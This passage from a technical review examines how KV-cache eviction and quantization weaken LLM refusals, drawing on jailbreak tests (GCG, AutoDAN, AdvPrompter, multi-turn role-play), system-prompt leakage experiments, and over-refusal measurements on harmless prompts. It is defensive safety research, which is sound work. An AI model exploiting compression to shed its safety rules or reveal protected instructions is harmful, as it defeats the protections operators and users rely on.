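Here *a* is the token's usual attention score and *ā* is the average attention score. The term *h* measures how far the token's key lies past a threshold in the harmful direction, and is zero for tokens short of it. λ sets the penalty's strength, and at λ = 0 the method is identical to FastKV. By default, the first four tokens and the 30% with the highest attention scores are exempt from the penalty.

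| Penalty strength λ | Attack success (%) | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FastKV) | 68 | 47.64 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 47.55 |
| 1 | 15 | 47.48 |
| 10 | 13 | 46.57 |
| 100 | 55 | 44.81 |
| 300 | 78 | 43.68 |

The best result, 13%, comes with a drop of about one point in the LongBench score, though a penalty of 1 achieves nearly as much with a drop of 0.16 points. The effect reverses at large penalties. Ni and Lao attribute this to the loss of ordinary content words, which leaves tokens that no longer represent the prompt and leads the model to produce template replies.

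Ni and Lao count an attack as successful when the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. A list of mental-health resources without such a phrase would count as a successful attack, so some of the 78% may be harmless replies to a garbled prompt.

Dilution also does not easily explain why the moderate penalties reduced attack success. The penalty makes FastKV more likely to drop tokens that look harmful, which should leave the model with even less evidence for refusing. Perhaps the remaining words no longer conveyed what the attacker wanted, or they prompted a stock refusal.

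The published settings aren't fully consistent either. If FastKV keeps 25% of the tokens and the top 30% are exempt from the penalty, the penalty cannot change which tokens are kept, because exempt tokens keep their full scores and all other scores can only fall. Since the results did change with λ, Ni and Lao must have kept more tokens in this experiment or exempted fewer. They state the 25% rate for the ten-seed attack tests but not for this experiment or for LongBench. If they kept more tokens on LongBench, the loss of 1.59 points understates the loss at the 25% setting.

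The fall from 68% to 13% across 104 test requests is too large to attribute to chance, even though Ni and Lao ran these attacks with only one seed. But the direction and the attacks both come from AdvBench, and Ni and Lao acknowledge that the direction may work less well on other kinds of prompts. They also did not measure over-refusal.

### Contrary evidence from RobustKV

According to Ni and Lao, an earlier paper, *RobustKV* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024), found that applying SnapKV at typical compression rates barely changed the success rate of two kinds of jailbreak attack. One was GCG, which appends a string found by an optimization program. The other was in the style of AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreak templates.

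Jiang and colleagues also used eviction as a defence. They observed that a jailbreak works only if the text around the harmful request draws attention away from it, so the request's words tend to rank lowest. RobustKV typically deletes the lowest-ranked 20% of tokens in every head, which suppresses the request. Ni and Lao describe the method as effective but note that an attacker could adapt by changing which words receive attention.

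RobustKV and refusal-evidence dilution start from the same observation, that the harmful words receive little attention, but they predict opposite results when eviction removes those words. Both could be right in different cases. The model may comply if it loses the words that make a request recognizably harmful but keeps enough to know what to write. If it also loses the subject of the request, it has nothing harmful to answer. The outcome may depend on the attack, the share of tokens kept and the layer where the words are dropped.

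Jiang and colleagues used different attacks and compressors from Ni and Lao, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. The difference in timing between SnapKV and FastKV could explain why the results differ, but Ni and Lao did not test SnapKV. Their finding also comes from a single target model, Llama-3.1-8B, attacked with AdvPrompter, so for now it supports a claim about FastKV in that setting but not about eviction in general.

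### Short attacks and long documents

Attack success and LongBench scores are also hard to compare because the two tests use inputs of different lengths. An AdvBench request is a single sentence. If the request, attack text and chat formatting total 80 tokens, keeping 25% leaves 20, and some of those are the recent tokens that FastKV always keeps. An 8,000-token document still has 2,000 tokens after the same compression, and most of the tokens it loses are irrelevant to the question. The flat LongBench score may therefore reflect the length of the input more than any special weakness of refusal.

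*Semantic Integrity Matters* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that dropping cached tokens hurts accuracy more on short prompts than on long ones, at least in arithmetic. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy fell from about 50% to 5% as the share of the cache kept went from 30% to 10%. With eight examples, it fell only from about 75% to 50%. The longer prompts were also more redundant, so the model could still draw on other examples after losing part of one.

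A fairer comparison would apply the same compression to short harmless tasks. Liu and colleagues came close to this by running six eviction methods on tests of knowledge (MMLU), common sense, arithmetic, programming and jailbreak resistance. Scores on all five held steady while the methods kept more than 40% of the cache. Below that level, arithmetic, programming and jailbreak resistance declined fastest, while knowledge and common sense held up best. A check with MMLU could therefore miss a loss of jailbreak resistance, but an arithmetic or programming test would probably give some warning.

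Liu and colleagues argue that dropping tokens does less harm on retrieval tests because only a few tokens in the input matter. In a chain of reasoning, nearly every token matters, and losing one can ruin the answer. A short harmful request is similar in this respect. Liu and colleagues also found that attention in the safety tasks concentrated on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. A method that deletes the system prompt could therefore harm safety more than performance on a knowledge test, where attention is spread more evenly.

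### Refusals in long prompts

Using long prompts in both tests removes the mismatch in length. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B a safety instruction, then 2,048 tokens of neutral filler, then one of 200 harmful requests. They evicted everything from the cache except the first four tokens and the last 30%. The model also answered 100 MMLU mathematics questions with the same filler, and its accuracy was 50.0% both before and after eviction. According to a trained classifier, it refused 99.0% of the harmful requests before eviction and 99.5% after.

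Eviction kept the last 30% of the prompt, more than 600 tokens, so it removed the safety instruction and most of the filler but not the harmful request at the very end. The test shows that the model could still recognize and refuse a plain request. The refusals did not depend on the safety instruction, since without it the model still refused 99.5% of requests before eviction and 97.5% after.

On 200 prompts from the official HarmBench set, the refusal rate measured by the classifier fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, or nine fewer refusals. This could be a small safety loss that the mathematics score did not reflect. The paired test gives a p-value of 0.035, but Chen, Zhou and colleagues made nine such comparisons with the classifier across models, methods and prompt designs. One result at that level would not be surprising even if eviction had no effect in any of them. SnapKV left refusals unchanged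 on the original 200 requests, which is consistent with the result that Ni and Lao cite from Jiang and colleagues.

The same experiments cast doubt on Ni and Lao's keyword labels. In a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, eviction cut the refusal rate from 96% to 39% when refusals were counted by keyword, but the classifier still labelled every reply a refusal. Some of the extra jailbreak successes under FastKV may also be refusals that don't contain the keywords.

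Chen, Zhou and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their results don't show whether a long context makes compressed models easier to attack. They cite Gupta's *The Safety Tax of Cache Compression* (2025), which reports that evicting cached tokens weakened safety and that pinning the safety policy's tokens in the cache reduced the loss.

### Rules that disappear from the system prompt

Models can be trained to refuse requests for weapon-building instructions, but training cannot cover every rule a particular business wants its chatbot to follow. Such rules often exist only in the system prompt, so evicting cached tokens can delete them. Providers have good reason to compress the system prompt because many conversations reuse it.

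Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, studied what happens to these instructions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Across 541 prompts based on IFEval, some instructions failed much sooner than others as compression increased. StreamingLLM, one of the methods they tested, keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones. Under this method, the model nearly always followed instructions about which language to use when compression was light, but these instructions failed quickly as compression increased if the prompt contained several instructions.

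Part of the difference arises because some instructions depend heavily on a few tokens and fail early even when they are alone in the prompt. The rest comes from what Chen, Geh and colleagues call eviction bias, where a method deletes more of one instruction than another. StreamingLLM and SnapKV keep more of the instruction that comes last, as does H2O, which ranks tokens by the attention they receive from all later tokens. K-Norm, which ranks tokens by the length of their key vectors, keeps slightly more of earlier instructions.

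Chen, Geh and colleagues tested a rule that matters for security by giving the model a system prompt with a prohibition on revealing its instructions and a directive on how to answer ordinary requests. They compressed only the system prompt, then either made an ordinary request or told the model to repeat its instructions. They measured leakage by how much of the directive the reply reproduced.

When the prohibition came first, the model generally kept following the directive well even under heavy compression. Leakage was low under light compression, rose sharply under moderate compression and fell again under the heaviest. Simple arithmetic explains this pattern for StreamingLLM. Suppose the prohibition and the directive are each 80 tokens long, and the method keeps the first four tokens and as many of the last tokens as fit in the cache.

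| Share of the system prompt deleted | Prohibition kept | Directive kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 100% |
| 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 75% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% |

At 50% compression, the cache keeps almost none of the prohibition but nearly all of the directive, so the model can still follow the directive or reveal it. At 90%, nothing stops the model from revealing the directive, but little of it remains. A provider who tested only the heaviest setting could therefore see little leakage and wrongly conclude that milder settings were safe.

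This is better evidence for a hidden safety loss than the comparison with LongBench, because both measurements use the same compressed system prompt. When Chen, Geh and colleagues put the directive first and the prohibition last, directive following degraded quickly instead. A standard instruction-following test would have detected that damage, so the order of two paragraphs can affect whether a benchmark detects the loss.

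They also tested what they call fair eviction, in which each method keeps as many tokens as before but keeps the same share of each instruction. With the lengths in the table and half the tokens deleted, StreamingLLM would keep 41 tokens of the prohibition and 39 of the directive. They scored the change by averaging the gain in directive accuracy and the fall in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When the methods deleted 40% to 70% of the tokens, fair eviction improved StreamingLLM's score by 0.22 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen. The gains were about 0.05 for SnapKV and at most 0.02 for H2O.

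Eviction bias therefore explains much of the leakage under StreamingLLM and much less under the other methods. An even split isn't enough, because K-Norm already had little bias but still did poorly on both measures when it deleted tokens that the model needed. Protecting the words in the prohibition that forbid disclosure and supply the refusal also reduced leakage, but a developer has to choose those words by hand.

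Developers already protect some tokens when benchmarks show that evicting them lowers scores. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) reports that under a tight cache limit, eviction removed the tokens that mark where instructions and questions begin. On prompts of about 1,920 tokens, no method without protection scored more than 12% of what the full cache scored. Losing one prohibition from a system prompt, however, may not lower a quality score at all, so ordinary testing gives developers no reason to protect it.

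The leakage results cover only two models, and they do not show that compressed models answer harmful requests more often. The prohibitions were also fairly weak. Chen, Geh and colleagues found a similar pattern on TREC, the question-sorting task from LongBench, with prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 words. When prompts ran to 3,000 to 4,000 words, the model leaked its instructions even without compression.

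### Finding a fact and following a rule

A needle-in-a-haystack score does not show whether such a rule still works. The tester's question comes at the end of the prompt, inside SnapKV's observation window, so the attention scores come partly from tokens that refer to the needle. This makes SnapKV more likely to keep the needle. A rule lacks this advantage because a user who wants to see the system prompt has no reason to mention the prohibition, and a provider who compresses a system prompt in advance does not yet know what users will request.

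A rule also has to last longer than a needle, because it must influence the reply until it ends, while a model can copy a needle in the first few words. In Feng and colleagues' summarization example, the half of the cache chosen by average attention held less than half of the total importance at 65 steps of the reply. They propose ranking each entry by the highest attention it received from any recent token, instead of the average, which raised the share held at the worst step from 33% to 61%. This could preserve a rule that only one recent token attended to, but they tested the method on LongBench and needle tests, not on rules or refusals.

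A rule may lose its effect even if its tokens stay in the cache, because the model has to carry information from those tokens through several heads and layers to affect the output. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) proposes that correct output depends on a small set of such routes, which extreme compression may destroy. Retrieving a needle and following a rule could depend on different routes, in which case a good retrieval score would be weak evidence that the model still follows the rule.

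A model must also obey a prohibition when a request conflicts with it, but nothing in a needle test competes with the correct answer. A model might be able to recite a rule and still break it. In the leakage experiment, reciting the instructions is the violation, so a reply that would earn full marks on a retrieval test counts as a failure. Chen, Geh and colleagues therefore considered LongBench's retrieval tasks unsuitable for that experiment and used question sorting instead.

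## Experiments that quantize the KV cache

Quantizing the KV cache adds some error to every comparison between a query and a stored key, but unlike eviction, it cannot delete a rule from the system prompt. The broadest study of its effect on refusals is *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, who also proposed the signal-to-noise argument about refusal directions. They conclude that a low-bit cache can destroy refusals while perplexity stays normal. Their data include very large losses of refusals, but perplexity rose steeply in nearly all of those cases. Their main example of a loss at normal perplexity mostly disappears when the refusals the model gained are also counted.

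### The models and the flip measure

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, which they left at 16 bits. Their software rounded each layer's keys and values and restored them before the attention step, so the rounding error already affected how the model processed the prompt. Each token had its own scale in each layer.

The 1,894 prompts came from five sets: 520 from AdvBench, 320 from HarmBench, 450 from XSTest, 541 from IFEval and 63 that the team chose or wrote. The last set mixes plain harmful requests, attempts to extract private information and jailbreaks. The models always generated the most probable token, and a classifier, WildGuard, labelled the replies. Its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 200.

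Their main measure starts from the requests that the original model refuses:

conditional flip rate = (refused by the original, answered by the copy) / (refused by the original)

If the original refuses 100 requests and the copy answers 15 of them, the rate is 15%. The calculation excludes requests that the original answered, so the rate does not fall if the copy refuses some of those.

### Three patterns of loss

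The table shows AdvBench results for six of the models. The paper reports the refusal rates and conditional flip rates, and the numbers of refusals lost and gained are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Cache bits | Perplexity (original = 1) | Original refusals lost (%) | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Refusal rate, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 1.03 | 15.2 | 50 | 44 | 63.1 → 61.9 |
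| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 1.10 | 10.6 | 40 | 40 | 72.7 → 72.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 4 | 1.03 | 5.4 | 26 | 8 | 91.9 → 88.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 1.26 | 20.1 | 96 | 6 | 91.9 → 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1.12 | 0.8 | 4 | 11 | 93.1 → 94.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 8 | 25 | 93.1 → 96.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 99.0 → 98.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 335 | 91.8 | 473 | 0 | 99.0 → 8.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 6,900 | 90.3 | 465 | 2 | 99.0 → 10.0 |

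The paper's main example is Mistral-7B. Quantizing its KV cache to 4 bits raised perplexity by only 3%, which many operators would accept, but the model then answered 50 of the 328 requests that the original had refused.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. Its perplexity rose by 12% at 4 bits and almost fivefold at 3 bits, but it lost only four refusals at 4 bits and eight at 3 bits. An operator who relied on perplexity would have greatly overestimated the damage to its refusals.

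Qwen-2.5-7B failed almost completely, and at much higher precision than the other models. At 6 bits its perplexity had already risen from 6.5 to about 1,800, so anyone measuring perplexity would have noticed the failure. Of the 18 plain harmful requests in the team's own set that it had refused at 16 bits, it answered five at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits.

These differences strongly support the paper's claim that no number of bits is safe for every model. Gemma-2-9B kept its refusals at 3 bits and lost them at 2, while Qwen-2.5-7B was already failing at 6. Larger size helped but did not remove the problem. The 72-billion-weight Qwen lost one refusal at 4 bits, six at 3 bits and 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

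### Refusals gained as well as lost

With a 4-bit KV cache, Mistral-7B answered 50 harmful requests that it had previously refused and refused 44 that it had previously answered, so the total it answered rose from 192 to 198 out of 520. A split of 50 to 44 is well within what chance would produce if flips in both directions were equally likely. On HarmBench the conditional flip rate was higher, at 20.2%, but the refusal rate again fell only slightly, from 35.6% to 33.4%.

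Mistral's 4-bit copy lost 15.2% of the original's refusals, which matters to anyone who needs the copy to behave like the original on each request. But that loss does not mean the copy was much more willing to help with harmful requests. Mixtral-8x7B shows this more clearly, since it had 40 flips in each direction and its refusal rate did not change.

Mistral and Mixtral start well below the ceiling, so flips in opposite directions can cancel, and many of their decisions may also be close to a tie. Even an 8-bit cache, which left Mistral's perplexity unchanged, flipped nine refusal decisions one way and ten the other. The paper cites identical outputs across three random seeds as evidence that the flips are reproducible, but the seed has no effect when a model always picks the most probable token.

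Some of the losses remain after the subtraction. Yi-1.5-9B at 4 bits lost 26 refusals and gained eight, which would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.003), while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Yi is therefore a better example of a hidden loss than Mistral, though its loss is much smaller. The loss did not carry over to HarmBench, where the same 4-bit cache raised Yi's refusal rate from 44.1% to 47.2%. At 3 bits, Yi's refusal rate fell by 17 points on AdvBench and 11 on HarmBench, while perplexity rose by 26%. Whether that rise would alert an operator depends on the threshold they set.

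With a 4-bit cache, the AdvBench refusal rate changed by at most 3.5 points in every model except Qwen-2.5-7B, and it rose slightly in three models. Among the models whose perplexity rose by less than 5% at 4 bits, Yi's refusal rate fell the most, by 3.5 points.

Llama's extra refusals at 3 bits don't indicate better safety either, because the share of harmless XSTest prompts that it refused rose from 7.6% to 30.4%. Some of its refusals may also have been mislabelled. When Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded only the keys to 3 bits, Llama stopped refusing 18 requests, but when they rounded the values as well, it stopped refusing only eight. For the 16 requests that it stopped refusing in the first case but not in the second, replies averaged 1,137 characters with only the keys rounded and 76 characters with both rounded. The replies with both rounded were also much harder for the original model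 to predict. The team concludes that WildGuard had labelled garbled text as refusal. That is plausible, although 76 characters is also about the length of a one-sentence refusal.

Other models refused more harmless prompts and also answered more unsafe ones. With its KV cache at 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2.0%, and answered 54.9% of the unsafe ones it had refused before. The team says the model lost the ability to tell the two apart, which is consistent with the rise in its perplexity from 5.3 to 225.

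Qwen's results at 4 bits are harder to interpret. By WildGuard's labels, it refused 97.2% of harmless XSTest prompts and only 10.0% of AdvBench requests. Its perplexity was about 45,000, not far from the roughly 150,000 it would have if it picked tokens at random, and it is hard to see how such a model could write usable instructions. Yet human annotators, who were instructed to label garbled replies as refusals, also put the loss of refusals at about 90%. Qwen had certainly lost most of its refusals, but it is much less certain that coherent harmful answers replaced them.

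### Would a capability test have given warning?

A later version of *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, subtitled *A 35-Minute Audit for Quantized LLM Deployments*, says that task accuracy, like perplexity, cannot detect lost refusals. The evidence for the claim about task accuracy is weak, because the study has no MMLU, LongBench or needle-in-a-haystack scores. Its only capability test with published results is IFEval, which the team ran only on Qwen-2.5-7B.

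Quantizing Qwen's KV cache lowered its capability score before its refusal rate. With an 8-bit cache, Qwen still refused 99.0% of AdvBench requests, the same as before, but the share of IFEval prompts on which it met every formatting instruction fell from 69.5% to 59.9%. At 6 bits, that share fell to 16.8%, while the model still refused 13 of the 18 plain harmful requests. An operator who ran IFEval would have rejected the 6-bit cache without testing safety.

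Variation between runs may account for some of the 8-bit drop. A second run of the unquantized 16-bit model, in a separate session, scored 64.0%, 5.5 points below the first. The collapse at 6 bits is far too large for such variation to explain.

The same problem affects the claim about the largest model, the 72-billion-weight Qwen. The paper says standard language metrics stayed largely unchanged, but its perplexity table shows a rise from 3.7 to 9,941 at 2 bits, where the refusals disappeared. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by only 10%, but few refusals changed, so there was little safety change that any metric could have missed.

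The study reports no task score for Mistral and Yi at 4 bits, where one would have been most informative because perplexity barely changed. It shows that perplexity can miss flips in these models, but not whether MMLU or a long-context test would also miss them.

### Scanning the layers

To find where the damage occurs, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and kept the other layers at 16 bits. They deliberately used a harsh form of rounding, with one scale for the whole layer, to make weak points show up clearly. They then counted the lost refusals on their 63-prompt set and called the layer with the most losses the critical layer.

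In Qwen-2.5-7B, most of the damage came from the first layer. Rounding that layer's cache removed 68.8% of the model's refusals, while rounding any other layer's removed at most 20.8%. In Mistral-7B, the largest loss from a single layer was 34.2%, and 12 of the 32 layers each caused a loss of more than 10%. The damage in Yi-1.5-9B was spread across many layers, with 33 of 48 each causing a loss above 10%. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest loss from any layer was only 5.4%.

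The first layer of Qwen stood out even more on AdvBench, where rounding its cache removed 82.9% of refusals. Yi had looked broadly vulnerable on the 63-prompt set, but on AdvBench it looked fairly robust, as rounding any single layer removed at most 5.9% of refusals. The smaller set includes jailbreaks and requests for private data, which may be closer to the boundary between refusing and complying. Yi also had only 34 refusals to lose on that set, so losing four was enough to put a layer above 10%.

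Rounding more layers did not always cause more flips. Mistral lost 81.6% of its refusals when its first four layers were rounded, but 60.5% when all 32 were. Errors in later layers may partly offset those in earlier ones, or the output may have become so garbled that the judge labelled more of it as refusal.

Rounding the keys usually did more harm than rounding the values. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen lost 475 of 515 refusals when only the keys were rounded and three when only the values were. The team suggests keeping only the keys at 16 bits in models like Qwen, which halves the memory that full protection needs. This would not work as well for Mistral, which lost 38 refusals from rounding the keys and 29 from rounding the values.

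This kind of scan finds the layers whose rounding changes refusals. It does not show that refusal is stored in those layers, because the team did not measure perplexity or any task score with only one layer rounded. Rounding Qwen's first layer, for example, could ruin everything the model does, not just its refusals.

### One scale or many

The next step in the diagnosis is to round the critical layer again, this time with a separate scale for each channel. If the losses shrink, the shared scale was responsible for them. The team calls the improvement per-channel reduction:

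reduction = 1 − (flip rate with a scale per channel) / (flip rate with one shared scale)

In Qwen's first layer, separate scales cut the flip rate from 68.8% to 31.2%, a reduction of 54.5%. In DeepSeek-7B, they cut it from 33.3% to 4.2%, a reduction of 87.5%.

The paper derives three types of failure from these numbers and the layer scan. By its argument about shared scales, a reduction above 70% means that refusal depends on channels with small ranges, and a reduction below 30% means that it depends on the outlier channels. The third type, which can occur alongside either of the other two, is damage spread over so many layers that repairing a single layer helps little.

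None of the eleven models had a reduction below 30%, so none is a clear case of refusal that depends on outlier channels. The paper discusses Qwen, at 54.5%, as if it were such a case, but a further test fits that description poorly. On AdvBench, rounding only the 5% of channels with the largest values in Qwen's first layer eliminated 16.1% of refusals, while rounding only the other 95% eliminated 75.1%. Rounding a random 5% eliminated none. The outlier channels matter more than their number would suggest, but most of the loss came from rounding ordinary channels.

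The classification also depends on the prompts. The paper recommends computing the reduction from as few as 20 prompts, but its own larger samples show that the result can change considerably. On AdvBench, Qwen's reduction was 74.2% instead of 54.5%, which moved it above the 70% line, and Mistral's was 64.4% instead of 76.9%, which moved it below.

This would have led to the wrong repair for Qwen. A reduction above 70%, with only two layers that each cause the loss of more than 20% of refusals, points to finer scales alone as the repair. But when the team tried finer scales on Qwen's 4-bit cache, Qwen still lost 88.2% of its refusals.

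The paper reports that the diagnosis predicted the right direction for ten models on 200 AdvBench requests not used in the calibration. But separate scales at the critical layer reduced the losses in all ten, so always predicting that they would help would have been equally accurate. OLMo-2, a 7-billion-weight model from a family outside the study, was a better test. The diagnosis indicated finer scales, which prevented 97.2% of the model's losses.

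### The repairs

The team used two main repairs, neither of which requires retraining. One keeps selected layers of the cache at 16 bits. The other, Group-64, gives each run of 64 channels its own scale. The table shows the share of original AdvBench refusals that each model lost with and without the repair chosen for it.

| Model | Cache bits | Repair | Lost without repair (%) | Lost with repair (%) | Share of losses prevented (%) |
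|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 | 97.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Group-64 | 91.8 | 2.7 | 97.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | Group-64 | 46.2 | 2.5 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | Group-64 | 51.6 | 7.6 | 85.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8 | 6.9 | 84.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | Group-64 | 19.9 | 5.4 | 72.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | Group-64 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 59.0 |
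| Mistral-7B | 4 | Group-64 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 52.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B, the ninth model in this comparison, had only four lost refusals to recover.

Qwen's results depended heavily on which layers were protected. When the team also tried protecting the two layers that an attention-based rule ranked highest, the model still lost 88.9% of its refusals. Protecting more layers did not always help. On the 63-prompt set, Qwen lost five of 48 refusals with its first two layers protected and eight with its first four protected. The paper suggests that a jump from 16-bit to 4-bit layers can itself do damage, but a difference of three prompts is weak evidence for that.

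KIVI, an existing cache quantizer that gives each channel of the keys its own scale, prevented 97.2% of the losses in Mistral-Small-24B at 2 bits. In DeepSeek-7B it prevented only 22.1%, even though that model's per-channel reduction was higher. The diagnosis is therefore a rough guide to how well finer scales will work.

Counting only lost refusals also makes some repairs look more effective than they are. With KIVI at 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 31 refusals instead of 50, but it also gained only 30 instead of 44. The repair made the copy agree with the original more often, but it barely changed how many harmful requests the copy answered, with the refusal rate rising from 61.9% to 62.9%. Qwen's and Gemma's flips nearly all went in one direction, so the repairs did restore their refusals overall.

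The repairs also use more memory than the paper states. It gives the overhead for Qwen as 7%, which is the share of layers kept at 16 bits. Each of those layers takes four times as much space as a 4-bit one, so the cache grows by about 21%. The difference determines whether the repair is worth using for Phi-3.5-mini, because keeping 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 3 brings the average to about 9 bits. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller, and Phi lost 0.6% of its refusals with one, compared with 6.9% after the repair.

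Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt can also help, though less reliably. It cut Mistral-7B's losses at 2 bits by 35 percentage points but increased Qwen's by 10.5.

### Serving software, draft models and long prompts

Most of these experiments simulated a compressed cache. To check that real software behaves the same way, the team ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with the cache stored in FP8. This eight-bit format has two versions. The e4m3 version uses four bits for the exponent and three for the fraction, which makes it more precise, while e5m2 uses five and two, which gives it a wider range.

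| Cache format in vLLM | AdvBench requests refused (of 100) | Original refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 99 | – |
| FP8, e4m3 | 93 | 7 of 99 (7.1%) |
| FP8, e5m2 | 69 | 30 of 99 (30.3%) |

Qwen's refusal rate was almost at its maximum before quantization, so the net loss here is nearly as large as the number of flips. The comparison also shows why the number of bits isn't enough to describe a quantized cache. All three 8-bit methods tested on Qwen use the same space, but with evenly spaced rounding it lost only 0.2% of its refusals.

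This is the study's most important result in practice, because FP8 is a standard option that operators can turn on with one setting. However, it comes from only one model, the one most sensitive to cache rounding. The team reports no perplexity or task score for these runs. Evenly spaced 8-bit rounding had already lowered Qwen's IFEval score, so an ordinary instruction-following test might well have caught the loss under e5m2.

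They also tested speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens at a time and the large model accepts or rejects them. Operators track the speed and the share of accepted tokens, so they might notice damage to the large model from those figures. The draft model was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and only the large model, Qwen-2.5-7B, had a quantized cache. At both 4 and 3 bits, the refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell from 63.2% to zero. The share of accepted tokens fell from 38.8% to 23.5% at 4 bits, which an operator could have noticed, but it rose to 43.4% at 3 bits.

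When the large model always picks its most probable token, speculative decoding should produce the same text as the large model alone. But in this experiment's baseline, the 16-bit pair refused 12 of 19 plain harmful requests, while the 16-bit model alone refused 18. Either the software changed the replies or the team scored them differently, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

Long prompts are the main reason to compress a cache, so the team tested whether losses grew with prompt length. They put 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before 100 AdvBench requests and used a 4-bit cache. Qwen lost 91% to 100% of its refusals at every length. Mistral lost 1.5% to 13.8%, with no steady trend, compared with 15.2% when no text was added. Mistral refused about 63 requests at each length with the uncompressed cache, so its losses amount to one to nine refusals. Added context did not systematically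 worsen the losses in these two models, but the test used only harmless filler and always put the harmful request last.

The study contains little about jailbreaks, which might be more sensitive to rounding than plain requests. Its own set has 23 jailbreaks, and Mistral refused only eight of them at 16 bits. In conversations where a user builds trust or sets up a role-play over several turns before making the request, a 4-bit cache eliminated 75% of Qwen's refusals and none of Mistral's.

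### Independent evidence

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, and the version subtitled *A 35-Minute Audit* report the same loss for Mistral-7B and cover the same number of models. All three papers come from one team and share their central measurements, so they are not independent replications.

Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 145* tested whether switching vLLM's cache from 16 bits to FP8, with nothing else about the deployment changed, lowers safety. It found no loss under its conditions, using a margin of three percentage points. Qwen's six-point drop under e4m3 would have exceeded that margin. Both results could hold if FP8 harms only unusually fragile models, and Qwen-2.5-7B was by far the most fragile of the eleven at 4 bits.

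## Comparing real rounding error with random error of the same size

Comparing rounding errors with random errors of the same size can test Kaya's two explanations for the disagreement between audits. If any errors that large have the same effect on refusals, random errors should shift them in the same direction as rounding does. If random errors don't do this, the direction must depend on the pattern of the errors, meaning which weights go up, which go down and by how much. In November 2026 Kaya ran this comparison on three small chat models, and the results favour the explanation based on pattern.

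### The models and the two settings

The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya rounded their weights with the default 4-bit method of mlx-lm, a program for running language models on Apple computers. This method gives each group of 64 weights its own scale.

The comparison used two test settings. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. In the free start, it received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. The original and every modified copy got the same prompts, always picked the most probable token and stopped after 128 tokens. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each reply did at least part of what the prompt asked.

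Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them, which made it harder to pick favourable comparisons afterwards. The plan was in a private repository, so outsiders have to ask for its history to check the dates.

### What 8-bit rounding changes

The 8-bit copies served as a baseline. They changed 3% to 10% of the judge's labels, with no clear net shift. They predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their forced-start replies matched the originals' word for word.

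The original Qwen2.5 and Llama models gave identical text when run twice on 100 requests, so the software did not cause these differences. A near tie between tokens early in the reply is a more likely cause.

At 4 bits, the share of changed labels roughly doubled, to between 8.0% and 18.5%. Because so many labels can change without a net effect, the main tests check for net shifts.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

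With a forced start, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original, by the judge's labels. On 68 requests only the 4-bit copy's reply was harmful, and on 33 only the original's was.

Kaya then labelled about 150 pairs of replies for this model by hand, without being told which copy had written which reply. The rise estimated from these labels was 19.4 points. Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as they began to comply, which the judge tended to count as harmless. The human estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points. The judge had classified both replies as harmless on 393 requests, but Kaya labelled only 25 of those pairs, so each one represents about 16 requests and can change the estimate by 2.8 points. The direction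 of the change is more certain than its size. Among the labelled pairs in which the judge had counted only one reply as harmful, Kaya found only the 4-bit model's reply harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9. Kaya, the study's author, was the only person who labelled the replies.

Llama-3.2-3B shifted the other way, and only in the free start. The original complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points when calculated from the unrounded percentages. The 8-bit copy showed no clear change. Kaya first noticed a 14.5-point drop on a separate set of 200 prompts, then confirmed the drop on the 400 new ones.

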